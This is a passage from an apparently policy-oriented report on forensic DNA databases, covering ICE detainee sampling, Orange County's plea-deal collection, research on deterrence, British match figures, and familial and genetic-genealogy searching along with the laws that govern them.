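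So 920,000 is better read as a rough upper figure for ICE. The total and the share of the offender index do not depend on which agency took the samples. Georgetown Law also projects that DHS may have supplied more than a third of that index by 2030 if everyone continues at their 2025 pace. That projection could also be too high if part of the growth in 2025 came from clearing the backlog.

The backlog also strains laboratories. Before 2020, critics of larger databases warned that samples from low-risk people would compete with crime scene evidence for laboratory time. Monthly submissions to the FBI passed 50,000 after the rule changed and exceeded 180,000 in February 2024. For 2027, the bureau requested 45 more staff and $23.4 million for DNA work.

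### What the government says the collection is for

The Justice Department justified the 2020 rule by calling DNA collection a routine way to identify people, like taking fingerprints and photographs, and by emphasising that the FBI would compare the profiles with evidence from crimes.

The second reason has some force. In August 2019 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, criticised CBP for failing for a decade to collect DNA from detainees. It said that people later accused of homicide and sexual assault had passed through custody, some repeatedly, without anyone connecting them to those crimes. Officials were already fingerprinting detainees, and it can seem arbitrary to check a detainee's fingerprints against old cases but not their DNA.

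The first reason matters more in court because of *King*, in which the Supreme Court approved DNA sampling as part of booking people whom police had good grounds to arrest for serious offences. Crossing the border outside an official entry point is a federal misdemeanour, but overstaying a visa is not a crime, and many detainees never face a criminal charge. The government therefore relies even more than Maryland did on the argument that sampling is a way to identify people.

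An internal email has made that harder. In March 2025 an ICE attorney wrote that the "primary purpose" of the power was to build a national DNA database for solving crimes, according to correspondence that Georgetown obtained and Biometric Update reported. The email does not bind the government, and the justices in *King* knew that Maryland would check DNA against unsolved crimes. Still, ICE's own attorney described the power much as Scalia had described Maryland's.

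The government also has a separate programme that tests whether an adult and child at the border are related. The test compares their two samples and doesn't need a criminal database. Yet by June 2025, CBP records showed that officials had sent the DNA of more than 133,000 children and teenagers to CODIS. DHS documents described routine collection as starting at age 14, but Georgetown found 492 younger children whose profiles CBP sent between January 2025 and January 2026, including 21 five-year-olds and a four-year-old Mexican child. DHS said that children's profiles had come through the family programme, but it did not explain why they were then sent to the FBI.

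If that account is right, it is a clear case of use drift, which a purpose limitation rule should cover. Officials took DNA to answer one question about a family, and police across the country could then search the profile. The FBI also keeps the samples, whereas British law requires police to destroy samples within six months in most cases.

American citizens have brought some of the new legal challenges. Four sued after federal agents allegedly took their DNA during protests outside an ICE building in Broadview, Illinois. George Retes Jr., an army veteran, sued separately after agents detained him during a raid on a California cannabis farm where he worked as a security guard. The 2005 Act's detention provision does not apply to citizens, so the government would have to justify these samples another way, most obviously by treating the people as under arrest.

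### Orange County's own database

Prosecutors in Orange County, California, began collecting DNA in April 2007 without any statute designed for the purpose. They offered to drop or reduce misdemeanour charges if the accused gave a cheek swab. Local people called the programme "spit and acquit". Roth described the result as the largest forensic DNA database in the country that no legislature had authorized.

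She watched the process in court. A prosecutor would call out names and take the defendants into the hallway as a group. Most had no lawyer. One was told his case would be dropped if he gave a sample and paid $75. Anyone who agreed walked down the hall to what looked like a bank teller's window, where an assistant took a photograph and a swab. The defendant signed a one-page form agreeing to "permanent retention" and giving up the right to challenge how the office obtained or used the DNA. About 15,000 people a year accepted, which at $75 each would bring in over $1.1 million annually. Federal grants covered much of the remaining cost, so the programme depended less on public budget votes.

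Some judges refused to approve plea deals with this condition, so the office introduced a version that didn't require a judge to approve a guilty plea. The office postponed the case for six months, then dismissed it if the defendant had given DNA and met the other terms.

The county's first contractor was the UK's Forensic Science Service, which tested the swabs and sold the office its database software. Less than two years after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's DNA database, a local journalist, Wood (2010), wrote that the huge database was a key to Britain's success in solving crimes, though she also mentioned the trouble innocent people had getting off it.

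There is a fair case for the deals. Nobody had to accept one, and a dismissal matters a lot to someone facing a fine or a criminal record. Tony Rackauckas, the elected district attorney who started the programme, also won the support of the county's elected Board of Supervisors.

But the office chose to sample people who were unlikely to leave DNA at the scene of a serious crime. It excluded defendants charged with serious or violent crimes and told its prosecutors to offer dismissals to people who posed no danger to the public. Typical charges were petty theft, marijuana possession and driving without a licence. UCI Law's *OCDA DNA Complaint*, written for a later lawsuit, cited the office's summary for 2018, in which only 0.67% of the samples matched DNA from earlier crime scenes.

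One local lawyer told Roth that a main point of prosecuting misdemeanours in Orange County was to fill the database. British police officers had said something similar about arrests, as the Human Genetics Commission heard. Both claims are hard to verify, but a prosecutor in Orange County who wanted more DNA could get it by bringing more misdemeanour cases.

Estimates of the database's size differ because the office disclosed so little. Roth put it at around 150,000 people, while The Intercept (2021) reported nearly 200,000 profiles as of 2019. That made it larger than many states' official databases.

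### The lawsuit and the settlement

In February 2021 two professors at the University of California, Irvine, William Thompson and Simon Cole, sued Orange County and its new district attorney, Todd Spitzer. They sued as taxpayers, so they could bring the case without having given DNA themselves. Daily Journal's *Irvine and O’Melveny & Myers sue over Orange County’s DNA collection practice* (2021) reported that they wanted the district attorney's office to stop collecting samples and destroy more than 182,000 records.

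Within months, a judge initially found too little in the plaintiffs' complaint for the case to proceed, and the Orange County District Attorney's *Judge Rejects UCI Law School Frivolous Lawsuit* (2021) said that the programme was "authorized by law". The District Attorney could argue this because California law did not clearly forbid a local database built on consent.

An appeals court revived the case on 11 April 2023, letting the professors pursue their claims that the programme violated defendants' rights to privacy, to a lawyer and to a fair process (UCI Law, 2023). However, the court was not persuaded that putting DNA in a plea deal is unconstitutional in every case (Law Commentary, 2024).

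Justice Eileen Moore doubted that the defendants had really understood what they were giving up. She also expected DNA to reveal much more about people as the technology improved, according to Courthouse News. The *King* majority had left the question of future DNA tests for a later case, but Moore thought those tests already mattered because the defendants were giving up their DNA permanently.

The parties eventually settled, and the district attorney agreed to limit the database, according to the Daily Journal's *Orange County DA agrees to limit DNA database in privacy lawsuit settlement*. Biesiada (2026), in *Is Orange County Done Tracking People's DNA?*, reported in October that the office would have to delete large parts of the database and pause new collection.

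The pause is not a ban, and the settlement does not decide whether prosecutors may build such a database. Deletion in Orange County may not remove every copy, because when a defendant gave DNA as part of a guilty plea, the office also sent the profile to the state for its database and eventually for CODIS. A profile collected outside the statutes could therefore end up in the system that Congress created.

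### New York's Suspect Index

The legal basis of New York City's DNA database is also in dispute. Its Suspect Index includes profiles that police obtained from things people had used and left behind, such as a cup used by Shakira Leslie. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city in *Leslie v. New York* (2026). Leslie has appealed, with support from groups as politically different as the ACLU and the libertarian Cato Institute, according to The Dispute Index's *NYPD Suspect Index DNA database* (2026). The police and the city's medical examiner say the database follows the law.

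Her lawyers argue in the appeal brief in *Leslie v. New York* (2026) that *King* does not settle the case and that the city has no special need for the programme beyond ordinary policing. In *King*, the Supreme Court treated a swab as part of an open booking procedure, like fingerprinting. It is much harder to describe collecting DNA from a cup that way when the drinker does not know the police want it.

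## 2009 to today: evidence on what larger databases achieve and what limits cost

For years, judges and legislators argued about DNA databases with little evidence of how much crime they prevent. A database can help police catch someone who offends again (detection), and it can also discourage people from offending because they know police have their DNA (deterrence). Official reports mostly counted matches, which don't measure deterrence because a crime that never happens leaves no DNA to match.

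Comparing people on a database with people who are not on it is misleading, because police usually add people they suspect of crimes, who would probably offend more often than average with or without a database. Economists have instead compared people released or charged just before a legislature expanded its database rules with those released or charged just after. The two groups should be very similar, except that far fewer people in the earlier group had to give DNA.

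### American prisoners and state crime rates

In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017), the economist Jennifer Doleac used prison records from seven American states to compare men released in the year before a state widened its DNA law with men released in the year after. Her samples contained 50,465 releases of men with serious violent convictions and 34,917 of men with serious property convictions.

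Violent offenders released after the change were 1.92 percentage points less likely to have a new conviction within five years. But the new laws had raised the share who had to give DNA by only about 42.5 points, since older laws already covered some of the men. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the requirement itself:

1.92 ÷ 0.425 = 4.5 percentage points

Before the changes, 27% of these men had a new conviction within five years, so the requirement cut that figure by about a sixth. For property offenders, the estimated fall was 2.4 percentage points from a base of 38%. That estimate was borderline statistically significant, and it halved when Doleac allowed for the month of release.

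These net figures probably understate deterrence, because being on the database also makes a man who reoffends more likely to be convicted. Doleac could see only whether the law required a sample, not whether anyone took it. Everyone she studied had been to prison, so the results provide little evidence about people who have only been arrested.

Another reason for caution is that a draft of the same paper (Doleac 2012) reported nearly the opposite result for individuals. Men with aggravated assault convictions were 23.4% more likely to have a new conviction within three years if they were on a database, which Doleac took to mean that detection outweighed deterrence. In the published article, the three-year estimate for assault was negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Because the estimate changed sign between versions, it deserves less confidence than its margin of error suggests.

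Doleac also examined whole states between 2000 and 2010. More crime leads to more convictions and therefore more profiles, so a simple comparison could make databases seem to cause crime. To avoid this, she predicted the size of each state's database from its 1999 conviction and prison figures and the dates of its laws. Suppose a state added burglars to its database in 2002, and in 1999 it had 50 burglary convictions and 200 imprisoned burglars per 100,000 residents. Its predicted database would grow by 250 profiles per 100,000 residents in 2002 and by 50 in each later year, regardless of how much crime there actually was.

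She estimated that each extra profile per 100,000 residents prevented 0.051 violent crimes per 100,000 residents a year. The average database grew by 2,183 profiles per 100,000 residents over the decade, which implies about 111 fewer violent crimes, or 26% of the rate in 2000. The estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 7% to 45% for violent crime and 5% to 35% for property crime. The upper end is hard to reconcile with her results for individuals. If the requirement reduced reconviction among violent offenders by a sixth, it seems unlikely to have nearly halved violent crime, since people with no record commit some of it.

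Even the lower end would be good value in purely financial terms. Adding a profile cost less than $40, and Doleac estimated that preventing a serious crime this way cost under $600, compared with about $7,600 through longer prison sentences and at least $26,300 through extra police officers. Her estimate for databases leaves out the cost of setting up laboratories. She said the loss of privacy was a separate matter and harder to measure.

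Advocates take these results further than the published article does. The Niskanen Center's *States should collect DNA upon felony arrest* repeats an estimate from the 2012 draft that sampling people arrested for serious felonies would reduce murders by 3.2% and rapes by 6.6%. Doleac herself has argued that adding felony arrestees and people convicted of misdemeanours would probably bring large benefits. Her 2017 article, however, covered only convicted felons and called for more research on everyone else.

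### Denmark's 2005 reform

Some of that research came from Denmark, in Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*. Until May 2005, Danish police could register only suspects in the most serious cases, and only when the investigation needed a profile. A reform then let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, such as burglary or simple assault. The share of charged men who went onto the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October. (Police were short-staffed over the summer and slow to stock swab kits, so the researchers left out June to September.)

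They studied 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, from two years before the reform to two years after it. The table shows their main results beside the American ones.

| People studied | Follow-up | New conviction, before the law changed | Effect of DNA requirement or registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, released after serious violent crime | 5 years | 27.0% | −4.5 points |
| US, released after serious property crime | 5 years | 38.1% | −2.4 points |
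| Denmark, charged men aged 18 to 30 | 1 year | 15.3% | −6.5 points |
| The same Danish men | 2 years | 29.8% | −7.5 points |
| The same Danish men | 3 years | 37.5% | −4.7 points |

The first-year fall of 6.5 points is a 42% reduction, the figure that advocates usually quote. By the third year the reduction was about 13% and only marginally significant. Some men may have only delayed offending, or the comparison may have weakened over time because unregistered men who reoffended after the reform were often added to the database too.

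The researchers separated deterrence from detection by looking at how quickly police brought charges. The laboratory needed up to four weeks to process a DNA sample from a crime scene, so if police charged a man within three weeks of a crime, a database match could not have led them to him. Any fall in these fast charges must have come from deterrence. Convictions following fast charges fell by 43% in the first year, while those following slower charges barely changed. Fewer crimes by registered men should have reduced slower charges too, unless the database was helping police solve more of the remaining crimes.

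Anker and colleagues estimated from this gap that registration made police three to four percentage points more likely to identify the offender. They also calculated that a 1% rise in the chance of being caught reduced crime among these men by about 2.7%, assuming that deterrence works equally well on crimes police solve quickly and those they solve slowly. If the deterrent effect differed by 20% between the two, the figure would change only to about 2.4% or 2.9%.

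Registration had its largest proportional effect on men facing their first charge. About 7% of them would normally have had a new conviction within a year, and registration cut this by 4.8 percentage points. Younger men also spent slightly more time in education, and men aged 24 to 30 spent about four more months in work over four years. These results favour adding people before they have a long record. British ministers made a similar argument when they extended sampling to everyone arrested.

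This is the best evidence available for a broad database, though it comes from one reform in one country. Men charged after the reform were somewhat more likely to face a violence charge and less likely to face a property charge. The researchers' checks suggested that these differences should not have affected reoffending, and they found no similar drop when they repeated the analysis with false reform dates in other years. A bigger problem for the British debate is that their main figures combine men who were later convicted with men who were not. The study therefore supports registering people at charge, but it doesn't separately measure the value of keeping an acquitted person's profile.

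### What British match figures can show

The British government claimed in 2014 that deleting innocent people's profiles had cost nothing. In the foreword to the annual report of the National DNA Database Strategy Board (2014), the Home Office minister Lord Bates wrote that it "has not led to any reduction in the number of matches". He compared two quarters:

| | April to June 2013 | April to June 2014 |
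|---|---|---|
| Matches to murders | 37 | 37 |
| Matches to rapes | 103 | 127 |
| Matches to other crimes | 6,141 | 6,111 |
| Total | 6,281 | 6,275 |

The totals are almost identical, but two things weaken the comparison. Bates described the 2013 quarter as falling under the old system, but about half a million profiles were already gone by then and the Home Office was deleting more. Laboratories also loaded more crime-scene profiles in January to March 2014 than a year earlier (9,052 compared with 8,442), which would tend to produce more matches.

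The government had earlier credited 7,990 matches to keeping such profiles, or about 500 a quarter. The 2014 figures make a collapse in matches very unlikely, but a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in them. They are also too early to include crimes that people whose profiles were deleted might commit years later, and they cannot measure lost deterrence.

The loss was probably modest, however, because police still run one speculative search before deleting a profile. The only losses are matches to later crimes and any deterrence that comes from people knowing their profile is still on file.

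Officials more often cite the match rate, the share of new crime-scene profiles that match a stored person's profile when a laboratory loads them. It rose from 45% in 2003/04 to 61.9% in 2013/14, and the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board reported 65.7% for 2024/25. A match gives police a name but does not by itself solve the crime, and the rate can rise while the number of matches falls. Between 2013/14 and 2024/25, new crime-scene profiles fell from 35,005 to 22,997 a year, and routine matches between scenes and people fell from 24,953 to 20,410.

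The rate also covers only crimes where someone recovered usable DNA. In 2024/25, routine matches amounted to 0.3% of recorded crimes. The figure was 26% for murder, attempted murder and manslaughter, 3.4% for burglary and 0.7% for rape.

For the same year, the board asked a few police forces what had become of their matches. They reported these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 53.1% |
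| Crime detected from the match | 28.3% |
| Person had legitimate access | 12.1% |
| No crime had taken place | 2.6% |
| Match corroborated other evidence | 2.5% |
| Crime already detected | 1.4% |

"Legitimate access" means the person had an innocent reason for leaving DNA at the scene, such as visiting or working there. If these forces are typical, about 19 of every 100 new crime-scene profiles produce a match on loading that leads to a detection (65.7% × 28.3%). The board warned that other forces might have different results.

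In 2013/14, by contrast, police reported solving 58% of crimes for which they had loaded a scene profile, compared with 30% of all recorded crimes. Part of that difference must come from the kind of crime that yields DNA, since an offender who bleeds on a window may leave other evidence too. The 58% is also much higher than the pilot's 28.3%, although the pilot counted only crimes with a match and so should have produced the higher figure. Either police now turn far fewer matches into detections or the forces counted differently, so the two figures do not show a reliable trend.

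### The 2009 attempt to calculate a retention period

Before there were any studies of law changes, the Home Office tried to use reoffending risk to work out how long police should keep an unconvicted person's DNA profile. In its May 2009 consultation, it drew on research from the Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science at University College London and argued that people arrested but not convicted go on to offend about as often as people who are convicted. The institute's director, Gloria Laycock, later said the research was unfinished and the government should not have relied on it.

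That November the Home Office published a new analysis based on re-arrest. It reasoned that someone who has just been arrested is more likely than an average member of the public to be arrested again, but that this extra risk shrinks with time. Once it has disappeared, there is no more reason to keep that person's profile than anyone else's. The Home Office put this point at about six years, which is why the 2010 Act had a six-year rule.

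An arrest is a poor measure of offending, though, especially for a policy about people whom no court has convicted. Police may stop someone again because they already know him, or because he lives in an area they patrol heavily. If so, treating arrests as evidence of risk uses past police attention to justify more of it. How long the extra risk seems to last also depends on the comparison group. Young men are arrested more often than the public as a whole, so young arrestees' extra risk would seem to last longer if they were compared with everyone rather than with other young men.

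The risk of re-arrest alone is not enough to judge whether a stored profile is useful. A group may have a high risk of re-arrest for offences that rarely leave DNA, or for offences that police would solve anyway. To base a retention period on evidence, the Home Office needed to know how many crimes police would solve or prevent in the fourth, fifth and sixth years because they still had the profiles. The Danish researchers came closer to measuring this for the first three years, but they compared registration with no registration rather than three years of retention with six.

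### A database of everyone

In 2007, Lord Justice Sedley proposed a DNA database that would include everybody, which would remove the need to choose whose DNA to keep and for how long. It would treat everyone alike, whether or not they had come into contact with the police, and Sedley wanted the law to allow its use only for preventing and detecting crime.

A universal DNA databank could also help innocent people. Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, an American group that works to overturn wrongful convictions, said in a 2011 interview quoted by Doleac that such a databank would reduce their number. Prosecutors sometimes resist releasing a prisoner even after a test shows that the DNA from the scene belongs to someone else. In some of Neufeld's cases, they relented only after a database identified that other person.

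A universal database might help British police solve roughly 2,200 more crimes a year, out of nearly seven million recorded. About a third of the 22,997 crime-scene profiles loaded in 2024/25, some 7,900, did not match anyone at first. The estimate assumes that a universal database would match all of them and that police would solve crimes from those matches at the pilot's rate of 28.3%. The true number could well be lower, since foreign visitors would be missing from the database and police would have caught some of these offenders later anyway. The 220,535 older crime-scene profiles that have no match would also yield a large one-off gain. Some of those crimes are presumably murders and rapes, so the benefit would be greater than its share of all crime suggests.

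But the government would have to add roughly 63 million people to get it. At the American price of up to $40 a profile, that would cost as much as $2.5 billion, plus the cost of profiling every newborn and immigrant. There would also be more false leads. The four-locus profile in the earlier burglary example would match about 615 of the people now on file by chance, but about 6,900 in a population of 69 million.

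Nobody knows how much crime a universal database would deter. The Danish men had all just been charged with a crime, and Anker and colleagues warned that their results "cannot be generalized to the full population". Most people are unlikely to commit a burglary whether or not the state has their DNA, so registering them can't deter much crime. It might deter some people from a first offence, but no country has provided the data to test this.

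Equal treatment is the strongest argument for a universal database, but it does not resolve the Strasbourg judges' objection about necessity in *Gaughran*. Sedley's strict limit on purpose also could not bind later governments. Once the state held everyone's profile, a future parliament could permit new uses without collecting anything more.

Evidence like Denmark's can settle the narrower question of what police gain by adding a particular group. The Danish estimates imply that registering 100 young men at charge reduces their convictions over three years by about 13, from 65. But police would also hold the profiles of about 62 men who would have had no new conviction in that time even without registration. Of every 100 men facing a first charge, about five avoid a new conviction over one year because of registration, and 93 would not have had one anyway. As a database expands to lower-risk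 groups, it takes in more people who would have had no new conviction anyway for each crime it prevents.

Better data could make these numbers more precise, but could not determine how many uninvolved people it is fair to register to prevent one burglary or one rape. Doleac thinks that storing a person's profile harms privacy very little, but she said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that not every community would want to keep expanding its database, "and that's fine", as long as people understood the benefits they were giving up.

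## 2002 to today: new uses of DNA already collected

Since 2002, police have used stored DNA profiles to find offenders' relatives, and have reanalysed old crime-scene samples to predict what an unknown person looks like or to find that person's cousins. Some have also searched DNA that hospitals collected for medical reasons. Police usually tried these methods before officials or legislators wrote rules for them.

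### Familial searching

A familial search looks for close relatives of the person who left a stain. Parents and children are the easiest to find because they share a number with that person at every locus. Siblings are harder to find because they inherit the same two copies at about a quarter of loci, one of the same copies at about half, and neither at the rest.

Software can rank candidates by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the two profiles are if the people are related than if they are not. Suppose a possible father and the crime-scene profile share one number at a locus where each has two different numbers. If that number appears on one in ten copies of the locus in the population, the ratio is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.1), or 2.5. Multiplying the ratios for sixteen such loci gives 2.5^16, or about 2.3 million.

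In a database of 6.15 million people, two or three unrelated people could score that highly by chance, so the search produces a list of families to look into. Detectives then narrow the list by age and location.

In 2002, South Wales Police used a relative's DNA profile to identify the man who had murdered three teenage girls near Neath in 1973. The killer's DNA matched nobody on the database, but it resembled the profile of a local car thief, whose father, Joseph Kappen, had died in 1990. Police exhumed Kappen's body, and his DNA matched the killer's.

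Britain ran only 39 familial searches in the year to March 2025. The method seems to have stayed rare because searches need approval from the chair of the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board or a nominee. But the board set this requirement itself and could relax it. The board has also bought software that calculates likelihood ratios, and planned to use it for a central familial search service from 2025/26. Searches should then become easier to run, and their number will depend even more on how readily the chair or nominee approves them.

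Database staff also find relatives by accident. To catch laboratory errors, they look for profiles that match on all but one or two values, and some of these near matches turn out to come from siblings.

### Markers on the Y chromosome

A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so men related through the male line usually have the same Y markers. The markers are therefore useful for tracing a family but weak for identifying one man.

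Experts also have to calculate the rarity of Y-chromosome profiles differently. The markers on a Y chromosome are inherited together, so experts cannot multiply the frequencies at each marker and have to count how often the whole combination occurs in a sample of men.

Britain is building a reference database for this purpose from about 10,000 mouth swabs, which it began collecting in 2023. If a Y profile appeared five times among 10,000 men, its estimated frequency would be one in 2,000, which implies that about 17,000 men across the country have it. If it did not appear at all, the sample would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three men in 10,000 have it. Both results are much weaker evidence than the "one in a billion" that courts are used to hearing for an ordinary profile.

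The reference database is a statistical tool. The board's separate plan to store Y markers on the national database matters more for privacy, because one man's record could then lead police to his male relatives. The board approved this plan without needing a vote in Parliament. Most people already on the national database would have to give a new swab before their Y markers could be added, because laboratories have destroyed their samples.

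### Predicting appearance and ancestry

A laboratory predicts appearance by reading single letters of DNA that differ between people, called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). Researchers first study people whose eye colour they know and work out which letters go with which colours. A laboratory can then read those letters in a bloodstain and calculate, for example, a 90% chance of brown eyes. Laboratories predict ancestry from letters that are more common in some populations than in others.

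In 2018 police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, tried this on an old murder case. A company called Parabon NanoLabs used the crime-scene DNA to produce a picture of the killer's likely face. Police published the picture but got no new leads.

A 2019 German law lets laboratories use DNA from a stain to predict an unknown person's eye, hair and skin colour and age, but not their ancestry. Supporters can fairly point out that police already publish witnesses' descriptions, which are often wrong. But a prediction of dark skin may direct suspicion at a whole minority and look like scientific evidence against each member.

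### How the Golden State Killer search worked

The same kind of markers can find distant relatives. On average, first cousins share 1/8 of their DNA through common ancestors, second cousins 1/32 and third cousins 1/128. With only 16 loci, a share as small as 1/128 can't be distinguished from chance similarity. With hundreds of thousands of SNPs, software can find the few long stretches that two third cousins inherited from the same great-great-grandparents.

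In the 1970s and 1980s a man committed at least 13 murders and dozens of rapes in California. Police had his DNA but no match. In 2018 investigators identified him in roughly these steps:

1. A laboratory made an SNP profile from DNA he had left on a victim.
2. Investigators uploaded it to GEDmatch, a free website where people compare results from home ancestry tests.
3. The site's software listed users who shared stretches of DNA with him, including a distant cousin.
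4. The team traced the cousin's ancestors, then worked forward through public records to find their living descendants.
5. They ruled people out by sex, age and where they had lived.
6. Police collected DNA that the remaining suspect, a former police officer named Joseph DeAngelo, had left on objects in public, and compared ordinary profiles.

The profiles matched, and DeAngelo pleaded guilty in 2020. The cousin's DNA had only produced a lead.

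No American law expressly allowed or banned such a search. GEDmatch's users had uploaded their DNA to research their families, and many did not know that police could search it. The company later required users to opt in to police searches, but police can still identify someone who never opted in if a cousin did. Police have also obtained warrants to search the profiles of users who had not opted in, and a security breach in 2020 briefly exposed every user's profile to police searches.

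The US Constitution may offer some protection, but courts have decided few cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Advances in DNA Analysis* (2025) notes that in *Maryland v. King* the Supreme Court considered only the standard police markers. An SNP profile used in genealogy covers more than half a million positions and can indicate a person's appearance and whether they carry a disease. Courts have not settled whether making such a profile is a search separate from collecting the DNA.

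### The investigators' case

Investigators want these methods because the cases are serious and other methods have often failed. Genetic genealogy has helped solve over 1,000 cases in the United States, according to *New Reports Call for Urgent Guardrails on Emerging DNA Technologies* (2026), from the Policing Project at New York University's law school. In one case, Bronx police had failed for more than two decades to find the stranger who raped a 21-year-old student in her apartment. Max (2026), in *A Bronx rape went unsolved for 20 years*, reported that a distant relative's profile on a genealogy site led police to Jancys Santiago. A jury convicted him, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

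The method can also identify victims. Police knew one murdered teenager only as "Chelsea Jane Doe" for nearly 26 years, until she was identified through genetic genealogy in the summer of 2026 as Tiffany Bradley (Dhandapani and Boyette, 2026, *‘A miracle’: Teen murdered nearly 26 years ago identified through genetic genealogy*).

These are much stronger reasons than the general hope that a larger database will prevent more crime. Police begin with a known, serious crime and DNA from someone who was probably involved, and they do not need to keep a profile of every innocent person whose relatives they trace. But the method works equally well on minor crimes, so its early use in serious cases does not restrict it to them later.

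In New York, officials still decide much of this. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner put a new procedure into effect in February 2026 through its laboratory manual, *Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy Testing and Familial Searching* (2026). In November the state's forensic commission was considering whether to let State Police laboratories use more detailed DNA analysis, according to *New York weighs a DNA option* (2026). The family of Kristin O'Connell, who was killed in 1985, has been asking for modern tests of the evidence.

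### The Justice Department's policy

The US Department of Justice issued an interim policy on genetic genealogy in 2019. It allows searches to investigate unsolved murders and sex crimes, or other violent crimes that pose a substantial and continuing threat, and to identify the remains of suspected murder victims. Police must first search CODIS and pursue other reasonable leads.

The policy covers federal agencies and any state or local force that uses Department of Justice money for these searches, but not a local force that pays for its own. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that the policy still appeared to be in force, almost six years after officials called it interim. The department now keeps its announcement of the policy in a web archive, with a general warning that archived information may be outdated. The department can change the policy without a vote in Congress.

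### Maryland's statute

Maryland's *Criminal Procedure* Act of 2021 went much further. It requires police to get a court's permission before a genealogy search. An officer must swear that the crime is murder, rape, another serious sexual offence, or an act that poses a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security. Police must also have searched the state and national databases with an ordinary DNA profile and found no match.

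Police may use only genealogy sites that tell users about police searches and ask for their consent. Laboratories may not test for disease or psychological traits, though the Act does not expressly rule out predicting appearance. Police normally need written consent to take DNA from a relative who is not a suspect, and if the relative refuses, they may not take it secretly.

After a case ends, the court must order the samples and genealogy data destroyed. Anyone who deliberately fails to destroy them can go to prison for up to a year. The Act also lets people accused or convicted of violent crimes request a search, which could help an innocent prisoner find the real offender.

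The Act requires the court to approve a search once police have certified that they meet the conditions, which limits a judge's freedom to refuse. Courts granted all 15 requests that prosecutors made in 2025, according to the Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2025 Report* (2026). The searches identified four suspects but had led to no convictions by April 2026.

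Police reported pursuing other leads first in only seven of the 15 cases. Some of the other eight may still have been lawful, since some searches were to identify victims and the Act allows exceptions for continuing threats. The office also listed a drug distribution case among the reasons for granting requests. Drug dealing is not one of the named crimes, so the case would have had to qualify as a substantial and ongoing threat. The office gave no details, but the case shows how a broad final category can let in crimes that a short list leaves out.

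Maryland has also loosened the Act twice. In 2024 legislators exempted searches meant only to identify a dead or missing person, as the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Criminal Procedure* (2025) explains. The next year a bill proposed removing the duty to pursue reasonable leads first, a change that the Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2025) called "a significant misstep". The version that became law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2025), took effect that October. Police must now swear that they do not know who the perpetrator is, but they need not have exhausted every lead.

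A third change would have let police use crime-scene profiles that are unsuitable for the state and national databases. In *Senate Bill 678*, Clark (2026) gave the state attorney general's support for extending genealogy to more cold cases. The ACLU of Maryland opposed the bill in its *Testimony for the Senate Judicial Proceedings Committee* (2026) because it would widen the pool of eligible DNA. The Maryland General Assembly's record, *Criminal Procedure* (2026), shows no progress after a committee hearing in March.

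The original Act required the state to begin licensing laboratories by October 2022 and genealogists by October 2024, but this part of the Act has never taken effect. About a year after the Act came into force, WMAR 2 News' *Maryland quietly shelves parts of genealogy privacy law* reported that the health department had suspended the task force writing the rules. In June 2026 the state still had no licensing board, because no one had funded one. A legislature can make police go to court by passing a statute, but to ensure that genealogists are trained, it also has to fund the system that checks them.

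Despite these disputes, almost all the police, prosecutors and public defenders consulted by the Policing Project supported three rules. Police should use genealogy only for violent crimes, missing people and unidentified remains, tell the defence when they have used it, and confirm a suspect with an ordinary DNA test before arresting him. Yet only two states have comprehensive laws on police use of genealogy.

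### DNA from victims and newborn babies

In February 2022 the public learned that San Francisco police had linked a woman to a theft using DNA she had given years earlier in a rape examination. The police laboratory had apparently been searching victims' DNA in unrelated cases for seven years. Federal rules keep such profiles out of the national index, but the city stored them in its own database.

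The district attorney and victims' groups condemned the practice, partly because it could discourage people from reporting rape. Later that year, California passed a law that lets police use a victim's DNA only for the incident under investigation and forbids them to compare it with DNA from other cases. This form of purpose limitation can work because police can easily tell whether a search concerns the same incident.

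Blood taken from newborns raises a similar problem. Every American state tests a few drops for serious diseases, usually without asking the parents for explicit consent, and some keep the leftover blood for years. A lawsuit filed in 2022 alleged that New Jersey police had obtained a baby's sample to investigate the father for a 1990s sexual assault. In California, reporters found at least five search warrants and four court orders for stored newborn blood.

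About 27% of American jurisdictions have no clear policy on police access to newborn screening samples, according to *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, a law review article. The article attributes this to a lack of imagination, since legislators who set up a health programme did not think of it as a source of police evidence. It also argues that each small extension tends to look worthwhile because an unsolved murder is easier to picture than a loss of privacy.

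Police could reply that courts already let them obtain medical records with a warrant, and that a murderer should not escape because the evidence is in a hospital archive. But parents cannot weigh the risk of police use if nobody asks them. If they see the test as a police tool, some may refuse it, and their children could miss treatment for a dangerous disease.

### When police turn to another database

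A serious objection to regulating DNA databases one at a time is that police may simply switch to another database, and there is some evidence for this. San Diego police acknowledged that state law limited the collection of children's DNA for California's database, then put samples they had taken by consent into a local database that the law did not cover. A private company advertised its database to police who were unhappy with CODIS's entry restrictions. Maryland bans familial searches of its own DNA database, but its police can look for the same relatives on a genealogy site.

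By this argument, legislators should instead write rules that apply to DNA wherever it is held. They could forbid police to collect DNA from people they don't suspect of a crime, and forbid anyone to use DNA for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

The argument is right about the gaps but can be taken too far. Investigators turned to genealogy mainly because it finds people who are not in police databases, and they would probably have wanted it even if CODIS had no restrictions. A narrow rule can still have some effect if the alternative is slower or more expensive. A strict ban on any second use would have blocked the GEDmatch search for the Golden State Killer, because the site's users had not uploaded their DNA to help police. A legislature could reasonably prefer Maryland's approach, which allows the second use with users' consent and a court's approval.

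### Three ways to limit new analysis

Legislators can restrict what police do with DNA, restrict what laboratories measure, or require them to destroy the sample. These controls prevent different things.

| Control | Example | What it prevents | What remains possible |
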